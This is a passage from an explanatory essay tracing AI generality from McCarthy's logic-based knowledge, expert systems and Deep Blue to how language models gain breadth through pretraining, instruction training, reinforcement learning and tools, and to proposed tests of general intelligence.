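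Another advantage of a sentence is that a program can use it for purposes its author never considered. McCarthy's example was the fact that colliding objects make a noise. A program could use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise it has detected, or to work out from a silence that two cars did not hit each other. He wanted a general database of such facts that any program could consult. It would cover what happens when a robot moves things around, what people can be expected to know about their families, and how buying and selling work. He thought finding a language for this knowledge was the key problem of generality.

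To describe actions, McCarthy used a notation called the situation calculus:

s′ = result(e, s)

Here s is a situation, e is an event, and s′ is the situation that follows. One axiom might be that moving a block puts it at its destination if the block has nothing on top of it and is not too heavy, and the destination is clear. The database also needs axioms about what stays the same, for example that moving a block does not change its colour. Without them, a program can infer very little about the result of a second action. Each new action or property requires more of these axioms, a difficulty McCarthy named the frame problem. The notation was also slow to use, because the theorem-proving programs of 1969 had no way to control their search.

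Many programs avoided such trouble by using a simpler language, and McCarthy used the canning of food to show what they lost. A container is sterile if someone has sealed it and all the bacteria in it are dead:

sterile(x) if sealed(x), and for every bacterium b in x, dead(b)

Suppose the database also contains the facts that heating a jar heats everything inside it and that a heated bacterium dies. A person can pick an arbitrary bacterium in the sealed jar and reason that heating the jar heats that bacterium, so it dies. The argument doesn't depend on which bacterium was picked, so all of them die and the jar is sterile.

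A typical rule-based program cannot take the last step. It applies a rule by replacing the variable b with the name of a particular thing, so it would need a list of every bacterium in the jar and would have to conclude that each one is dead in turn. It has no way to conclude that heating the sealed jar would kill all the bacteria at once when nobody has listed them. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, has the same limitation when a programmer writes the definition in the obvious way.

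McCarthy admitted that most everyday human activity seems to involve only the simpler kind of reasoning. He also recognised that programmers accepted the limitation because every increase in what a language can express complicates the search for an answer. Ernst and Newell had run into much the same trade-off in GPS.

### Why the exceptions never end

A more expressive language does not solve the problem of exceptions. Suppose the database contains the sentence "birds can fly". That sentence needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet encased in concrete. However many exceptions are included, a critic can always think of one more.

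The puzzle about the missionaries has the same weakness. In a 1980 paper, McCarthy imagined giving it to someone who suggests walking upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out a bridge, or specify that the boat has oars and doesn't leak. People know which possibilities to ignore, but with GPS, the person who set up the problem had excluded them in advance.

Ordinary logic can't accommodate new exceptions to a rule because it is monotonic: adding a fact never removes a conclusion that already followed. In the late 1970s, McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow a program to withdraw a conclusion when it gets new facts. A programmer can write the rule "a bird can fly unless something about it is abnormal", and the program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the facts it is considering imply otherwise. The programmer can later add an exception,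 such as feet set in concrete, without rewriting the rule.

This was an advance, but it did not produce the database. Whenever McCarthy and his colleagues settled on axioms, they could think of situations where the axioms did not apply. Even with "the book is on the table", one can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or whether "on" means anything in a spacecraft. McCarthy concluded that there is no most general context and proposed attaching a context to every sentence, though he called his proposals "unpleasantly vague".

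The largest attempt to build such a database was Cyc, which the Stanford professor Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Lenat's team typed in the knowledge that encyclopedia articles take for granted. For example, someone who reads that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened has to supply the facts that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Lenat first estimated that Cyc would need a couple of million general statements. By the time of Nilsson's book it had more than five million, and Lenat had raised his estimate to about 200 million. The team divided the knowledge into thousands of small theories, each consistent within itself, which was one practical answer to McCarthy's problem of context. Cyc still failed at some reasoning that people find easy, and it could not reliably translate ordinary English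 questions into its own language.

Thirty years after Dartmouth, McCarthy judged that the problem of generality in AI was "almost as unsolved as ever". He said that he might have been discouraged from pursuing logic if other methods were having significant success with generality, but they were not. He mentioned in passing that some people thought knowledge might consist only of examples, extended by strong mechanisms of analogy, and he wished them luck in working out what those mechanisms were.

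### Expert systems

The programs that succeeded in these years needed far less knowledge of the world. An expert system applies hand-written rules from specialists in one field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that the middle range of such systems relied mostly on "canned problem-solving tactics" rather than first principles.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, worked out which bacteria were causing a patient's infection and recommended drugs. It had a store of facts about the patient, a set of rules, and an inference program that applied the rules to the facts. One rule, in simplified form, was that if an organism is round, grows in chains and keeps a certain violet stain, it is probably a streptococcus. To identify an organism, MYCIN found the rules that could identify it and tried to establish their conditions. It used other rules to establish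 some conditions and prompted the doctor for others. It attached a number to each conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it.

This procedure resembles the subgoals of GPS, and McCarthy traced the design, a single goal-seeking mechanism with replaceable rules, to Newell and Simon's work of the 1950s. Companies later sold expert system "shells", inference programs without rules. A customer could fill one shell with rules about infections and another with rules about oil drilling. The inference program was therefore fairly general, but the customer's rules made each finished system narrow.

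The knowledge in MYCIN was also thin. It had many rules for identifying a bacterium from symptoms and laboratory tests, but its notation could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or represent any other process that takes place over time. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), McCarthy reported that MYCIN, when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. He remarked that the drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. A doctor would know to replace the fluids that a cholera patient loses. MYCIN could not detect the omission because it did not represent how the patient's condition would change during treatment.

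In business, a system could be useful without any such understanding. R1 helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computer systems. Muehlhauser quotes the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Digital had 40 expert systems in use by 1988. The chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. By these unaudited estimates, DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 each per year, and R1 saved 400 times as much. An expert system's value depended heavily on whether its task was both self-contained and expensive to get wrong.

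### What makes a program narrow

Three features keep programs like these narrow, and the chess computer Deep Blue had all of them.

Deep Blue's representation was fixed. It stored the positions of chess pieces on 64 squares, and some of its hardware only generated and scored chess moves. A user could not describe a Go board or a sick patient to it.

Deep Blue also had a fixed objective. It chose the move that gave it the best prospects of winning. A human grandmaster can play a gentle game against a child or explain a mistake, but Deep Blue would have needed new software to do either.

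Finally, its knowledge was of no use outside chess. Its designers encoded the value of pieces, the safety of the king and the standard openings as scores and tables for chess positions, such as a bonus for a well-placed rook. Another program could not use these to plan a military campaign or even to play checkers. McCarthy had hoped to avoid this problem by writing knowledge as sentences in logic, so that any program could use a fact about collisions, for example.

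A program can have a general method and still fall short of general intelligence. Deep Blue's narrowness did not come from its basic search method, which programmers have also used for checkers and many other games. The method examines moves, replies and further replies, and assumes that each side will choose its best option. Unlike Deep Blue, GPS could take a new objective and new operators from a user, but a person still had to fit each problem into its representation, and it carried nothing over from one subject to another.

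### Why the field turned

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson described a major shift of emphasis, some time in the 1970s, from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialised. One reason he gave, which Muehlhauser quotes, was that building general, intelligent systems had turned out to be "very hard".

The early methods did not scale, because the number of possible sequences of operators grows exponentially with the length of a solution. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were useful only for simplified problems in restricted areas. Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, recalled finding the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in "explosive growth" as a first-year student in 1974. A few years later, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had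 turned out to be only demonstrations. Specialising helped with both main obstacles by reducing the number of possibilities a program had to search and the amount it had to know.

Funders also wanted practical results. An American advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text or was about to, and the government cancelled its support for translation projects. The Mansfield Amendment then required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and a major AI funder, to fund research with a military mission instead of basic research. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill criticized AI research in a 1973 report, and the government then ended its support for the field at all but two universities. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) treats the shift from basic to applied research as a distinct stage in the history of American AI.

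Calling this period the first AI winter, as many accounts do, exaggerates what happened. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s and points out that four of the first ten Turing Award winners were AI specialists. Nilsson likewise regards the decade from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom. In his view, the cuts caused difficulties for basic research, but the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. More of the money, then, went to work with a practical use.

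Pressure from funders does not fully explain the turn to narrow programs either. Work on Dendral, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, began in 1965, before any of these decisions. Its builders had already found that detailed knowledge of one subject could achieve more than a general method. Researchers seem to have turned away from the general problem first because it was difficult, and funders and customers then gave them good reasons not to return to it.

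Companies began buying expert systems in the early 1980s, after R1 had shown that such a system could pay for itself. Nearly every large American corporation set up an AI group. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, partly in response. The consortium paid for Lenat's first decade of work on Cyc, so a little of the money from the boom in narrow systems went to general-purpose AI.

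When excitement about expert systems faded in the second half of the 1980s, researchers became more modest still. Nilsson writes that they were satisfied to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, word processors and other ordinary software. They talked more about helping people and less about replacing them.

### Nilsson's "Eye on the Prize"

Nilsson argued in his 1995 article against settling for narrow programs. He thought the field was beginning another transition, which would revive efforts to build programs with general, humanlike competence. He wanted to keep the narrow programs as tools for the new general ones to use, much as people use tools.

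Nilsson used "habile", an old word for skilful, to describe a system that would learn to use specialised programs, such as a chess program or a medical expert system. It would not need to contain all their knowledge, just as an accountant can use a spreadsheet without being able to do all its arithmetic mentally. MIRI's "Kludge AI" had no program that could learn to use its other programs.

In 1996 Nilsson turned the idea into a challenge to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. The people in the building would know only what the robot could sense and how it could move. They would ask for whatever seemed reasonable, so the robot would have to plan and learn tasks that its programmers had not anticipated. His employment test of 2005 extended this approach to paid jobs in general.

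Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected human-level AI as a research goal. They argued that programs already outperformed people in many areas and that there was no shortage of human minds. They added that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds. Nilsson answered that scientific curiosity about the brain and the wish to replace expensive human labour would keep researchers working on the remaining human skills. His point about labour has held up well, as the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter shows.

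Nilsson was less accurate about timing. Fifteen years after announcing a transition, he said only that human-level AI would probably arrive sometime this century. The general programs that eventually appeared were language models. They can use calculators, search engines and other specialised software, but their generality came from training on huge amounts of text, not from a database of axioms or a better version of the General Problem Solver.

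## How one trained network comes to do many tasks

A language model starts out with an objective as fixed as Deep Blue's. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. The text covers nearly everything people do and think about, whereas Deep Blue's objective covered only chess positions. Predicting this text well requires many different abilities, which nobody has to list in advance.

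### Predicting the next token

At every position in a text, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the network predicts:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

θ stands for the weights, T is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, and Σ sums over all positions. The loss is the average surprisal per token, measured in bits. Surprisal is higher when the network gave the token a lower probability. A token adds one bit to the sum if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand.

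Suppose that every word is one token and the text contains the sentence "Mira bought three boxes of six eggs, broke two eggs on the way home and was left with sixteen." Grammar alone shows that the last word is probably a number. If the network spread its probability evenly over a hundred numbers, its loss on "sixteen" would be 6.6 bits. A network that could multiply three by six and subtract two might give "sixteen" a probability of 90%, which would reduce the loss to 0.15 bits.

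To predict the last word of "The river that runs through Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade is the Danube," the network needs a fact about the world in its weights rather than arithmetic. A third sentence takes some understanding of people: "Anna heard her brother's key in the door and pushed his half-wrapped present under the bed, because she wanted it to be a surprise." The last word depends on why Anna hid the present. If she had hidden a packet of cigarettes, "secret" would have been a better guess.

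Networks also lower their loss to some extent by memorising answers. But a memorised answer helps with only one version of the sentence about Mira, while a procedure for arithmetic also helps with the countless variants that use other numbers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the same advantage in terms of compression. A model that predicts data can also compress it, into a file whose size in bits is almost exactly the model's total loss. A short rule that covers many cases takes up less space than a list of them.

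The same arithmetic shows why some skills stay weak. If a skill saves six bits but matters for only one token in a million, learning it lowers the average loss by six millionths of a bit. Pretraining therefore does very little to teach that skill, however useful people might find it.

### Learning a task from the context window

In-context learning means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the context window, with no change to the weights. Suppose a user types three lines: "cow, spider: 12", "duck, ant: 8" and "bee, horse:". The task is to add up the animals' legs, so the answer is 10. To produce it, the network has to infer the task from two examples, retrieve the number of legs each animal has, and add the two numbers. Its training data may never have included this task, but did include facts about animals' legs and examples of addition. The network is still only predicting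 the next token, and "10" is the most likely one after those lines. Pretraining prepares it for this because ordinary text is full of lists, tables and exercises that follow a pattern.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt widely known. This ability greatly widened the range of tasks one model could do, because users could now define the task. The General Problem Solver needed someone to write out the states, operators and differences for every new subject, whereas a language model may need only a couple of examples in plain text. The model loses what it learned from the examples once they leave the context window.

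Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested how far a new task can be from the training tasks, using small networks and very simple tasks. Each task was a hidden list of ten numbers. An example showed the network ten inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs after each had been multiplied by its hidden number. After up to 50 examples, the network had to predict the output for new inputs. Every possible task can be pictured as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 networks on tasks from caps around one pole, ranging in size from 15 degrees to the whole sphere, and then tested them on tasks from the entire sphere.

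Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside their cap and badly outside it. Above that size, they did about equally well on the entire sphere, including the tasks directly opposite the centre of the cap. This change happened at about 135 degrees when the examples contained random errors. So a network can learn a method that works beyond its training tasks, but the training has to be very varied. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere. All the tasks were also of one mathematical type, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network trained on, say, poetry could do accounting.

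*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving mathematically, again for simple tasks, that a network trained on enough variety can handle tasks that had no chance of appearing in its training. But the new tasks must not be "totally unrelated" to those in pretraining, according to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025).

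### Instruction training

After pretraining, a network continues the text it is given, which is often not what a user wants. Given "Write a polite reply to this wedding invitation", it may produce another writing exercise, as if the prompt came from a textbook. In instruction training, the network is trained further on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to carry out requests.

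The researchers who introduced the method used 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 examples from each. To see whether the training helped with new tasks, they left out one type of task, such as translation, trained on the others, and tested on the missing type. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that networks with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters got better at the missing type, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The original explanation was that a small network uses up its capacity on the training tasks.

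Instruction training seems to make existing abilities easier to use more than it creates new ones. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-trained 90 models, using 37 tasks, and compared them with the original models. They gave the originals a few worked examples in the prompt, because those models usually fail without them. On tasks unlike any in the instruction training, the trained models solved nothing that the originals could not solve from examples. The models dated from 2023 and had 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones. Still, it suggests that pretraining had already set the range of tasks the models could do, and that instruction training let people get them to do more of those tasks without giving examples.

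Varying the wording of the training instructions also helps, because a network can learn to ignore a prompt that is the same in every example. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varied prompts largely fixed this in two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and an arithmetic card game. The networks then handled versions of the instructions they had never seen.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

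Imitating good answers can improve a model only up to a point, because someone has to supply the answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are easy to check. The method broadens what the model can do only if practice in these subjects helps with others.

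In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned by reinforcement, and the other by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Both became much better at mathematics. On a programming test, the reinforced copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitating copy fell to 21.9%. On an instruction-following test, the reinforced copy went from 69.2% to 70.0%, while the imitating copy dropped to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement had changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation had, which may be why the reinforced copy kept its other skills.

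Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.2 points in others. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming and one in other fields that require knowledge. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own subject. Training in mathematics helped with programming, but training in either made the model worse at questions about law, finance and medicine.

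The most detailed results come from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
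| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved performance in mathematics, but performance in logic improved almost only with training on logic problems. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included plenty of mathematics but few logic puzzles, so practice on any subject could bring out existing mathematical ability, while logic had to be learned from scratch.

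The gains in mathematics are probably inflated. Yang and colleagues measured the untrained model at about 40% on the mathematics test, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same model at 71.6% on the same test. Given the lower baseline, some of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Yin and colleagues' mathematics training raised the score by only 8.2 points, and they checked that nearly all of that gain came from fewer reasoning errors.

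They also found that training on mathematics transferred strongly to programming, raising the score on a test of short programs from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the mathematics problems included almost no programming. But the mathematics-trained copy did worse at conversation than a copy that had practised on open-ended requests, with a second model scoring its answers. On a test in which another model compares answers to such requests, the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9% of comparisons and the conversation-trained copy won 61.2%. The conversation-trained copy also scored almost as well at mathematics, with 79.2% against 79.8%, although it had never been shown a correct answer.

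These results don't all agree. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics often made models worse at programming. Transfer can also vary between social tasks of the same kind. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model to haggle in one online marketplace raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but training it to arrange meetings made it worse at haggling. Skills generally seem to carry over when the new task resembles the practised one or was well covered in pretraining. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

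### Tools

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, because a correct solution that never appears among its attempts can't be rewarded. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) offers a proof that letting the model run code removes part of this limit, since the model can then produce solutions that it could not produce with text alone.

To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a few lines of code. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the code and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. A model can write a short program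 that counts down from 9999 and tries 4,306 numbers to reach the answer, 5694. Working through all those numbers in words would take the model many thousands of tokens, and it could make a mistake at any step.

Using only mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use such a tool. They then tested it on questions from other fields, including physics, biology and business. It averaged 53.2% on three general tests, compared with 44.7% for a standard version that had neither the tool nor this training. Giving the standard version the tool without the training lowered its average to 38.7%, so models have to learn when and how to use one. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the extra practice in reasoning.

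Tools also broaden what a network can do, without the network having to learn each skill. A language model can play superhuman chess by calling a chess engine, even if it plays poorly on its own. Nilsson had something like this in mind with his "habile" systems.

### Language as the task that opens the rest

Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks this breadth comes from the nature of language. He accepts that a language model, like a chess program, is trained on one specific task. But he told Musser that the task is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A model that can also call on other programs through language can do even more.

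He does not claim that human minds work this way. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He says linguistic ability and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model.

The three example sentences support his argument about what prediction requires. The transfer experiments make "complete" look too strong, at least for small models. A network may learn to predict most of what people write and still lack a skill that rarely affects the next word, such as solving knights-and-knaves puzzles.

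Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, or use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. If breadth is defined by the tasks a system can do, a wasteful system can still be broad. Bach's objection matters more for tasks that little has been written about. A person can become competent at an obscure job after a few weeks with a colleague, but a system that needs a huge number of examples may never get enough of them.

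### The case for specialisation

Some researchers think that generality is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even people are not general. They say evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and planning, and that people mistake these skills for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can build a much stronger player without great difficulty, so Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

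Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, which Elon Musk endorsed, the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is true of brains. They add that even if it is, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

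Both sides have a point, but they compare people with different things. Human abilities cover a very small part of the set of all computable problems, though they are much broader than a chess engine's. Most definitions of AGI need only the comparison with systems like the chess engine.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, which avoids an endless list of tests. They expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world behaves. They doubt that predicting tokens will be enough, partly because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 −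 e)ⁿ, which is only 37% for a thousand tokens with an error rate of one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, which fits poorly with models that can run their own code and read the result.

Their goal is also more compatible with generality than the title suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would, given enough time, meet even McCarthy's demanding standard for a general machine. The disagreement is over whether one trained network should do everything or many specialized systems should divide the work.

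### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues draw part of their support from the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. One version concerns learners that have to sort things into two classes. It says that every learner has the same average accuracy on examples it has not seen, 50%, if the average gives equal weight to all possible problems:

average over all f of accuracy(A, f) = 1/2, for every learner A

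Here f is one way of assigning the correct labels, and the accuracy counts only unseen examples.

Suppose a learner has to sort five mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and it has seen the correct labels of four. The fifth could be either. Under the theorem, both possibilities count equally, however strongly the first four suggest a pattern. Any guess is therefore right in half the cases, so no learner can do better than chance.

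A similar theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the options in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Real sets of problems rarely meet this condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would produce a jumble of spikes that resembles no landscape on Earth. A method that walks uphill works on the real map because neighbouring points have similar heights.

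Goldblum and colleagues make a similar reply for learning. Nearly all possible datasets are random noise, which can hardly be compressed. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well because they contain patterns, and datasets from very different fields share some kinds of pattern. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by arranging tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as pictures and feeding them to networks designed for images. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training.

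*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) warns that the unevenness of real problems does not, by itself, show which method to use. A learner does well only if its preferences match the patterns in the world. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are important to this reply because they offer evidence that neural networks' preferences match those patterns across many fields.

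Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that the theorem rules out a system that excels at every computable problem. But it is no reason to think that one system can't do most of what people do. It also doesn't favour specialised systems, since they too score 50% when averaged over all possible problems.

### One network or many specialists

The stronger argument for specialists, made by Goldfeder and colleagues, is that a system with limited capacity and computing power can usually do better at one task if it uses none of them on other tasks. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the network worse at another. AlphaFold became so good at predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that alone.

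Some experiments support this. Networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on a small range of tasks needed fewer examples to do well within that range than a general statistical method did. Yang and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics after science lowered its score on the science test by 12.9 percentage points.

But the damage depended on the order of training. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic problems together, their model scored 95.4% on logic, against 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. It also did slightly better in science than the science-only model (40.0% to 38.3%) and slightly worse in mathematics than the mathematics-only model (80.4% to 82.8%). The mixed model may have had more training in total, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. Still, it shows that a model can learn several subjects without losing much accuracy in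 any of them when the subjects have something in common.

Proteins and laundry have much less in common, so the specialist may well keep its lead there. Goldfeder and colleagues allow one exception, a general system with specialised parts inside it. Many large language models already work somewhat like this, sending each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A general model that calls AlphaFold as a tool would also combine generality with specialisation. In both cases the user deals with one general system and doesn't see the specialised parts.

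## How generality is tested

Most tests of generality measure what a system can do, not how it works inside. Depending on the test, this may be doing paid jobs, succeeding in every possible environment, showing separate mental abilities, or learning something new quickly. The leading models of late 2026 do very well on some of these tests and badly on others, so whether AGI has arrived depends largely on which test is used.

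### Paid jobs

In 2005, Nilsson proposed the employment test to replace Turing's imitation game. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His measure of progress, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson suggested using the job classifications of America's Job Bank, an online service for job seekers, as the list of jobs. Examples on his lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. Some of these jobs are physical, so a system that could do all office work still could not do every job on the list. The fraction of jobs a system can do also depends on how the list divides up work. A list with forty kinds of engineer and one kind of cleaner will give a different result from a list that weights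 each job by the number of people who do it.

A thousand narrow programs, one for each job, could also score well on this measure, but Nilsson argued against building them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his case for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. His proposal, which is close to Turing's child-program, was to begin with a system that had a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

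Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel and Bach, adopted Nilsson's goal and added a list of requirements. One was that the system must be able to take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not meet this requirement, because moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming. Adams and colleagues compared such reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person who has to take on a new kind of task.

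MIRI considered the employment test harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. The college test would expose a failure of long-term memory that a single exam can miss, because a student has to remember in the third year what they learned in the first.

### Every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people or jobs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they proposed this measure:

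Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses an action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A maze and a game of chess are both environments.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
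- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting avoids the tie between algorithms in the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives all problems equal weight, and it answers Majumdar's question of which mix of tasks to use.

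Its mix of environments is odd, however. Suppose there were only three, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that collects 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others scores 0.9/8, or about 0.11. A broader agent that collects 0.5 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others scores only about 0.09. The specialist scores higher because the simplest environment has 128 times the weight of the most complex one. A realistic simulation of nursing or tax law would take an enormous program, so either would have almost no weight.

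Nobody can compute the measure, because no program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, someone could use it to write a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, that searches through all environments, finds the first one whose K is above a million bits, and simulates it. Because this short program simulates the environment, K could be a few thousand bits at most, which contradicts the result of the search. Even if K were known, a tester would still face an infinite number of environments.

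The formula is still useful for describing what an ideal test would measure. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related, practical test that automatically generates interactive environments and suits agents with very different levels of ability and speeds.

### Ten abilities and one score

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues returned to using people as the standard. They defined AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and turned that definition into a score out of 100, with up to ten points for each ability. They based the tasks on those that psychologists give to people, and used them to test two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

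| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
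| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest number in a list quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

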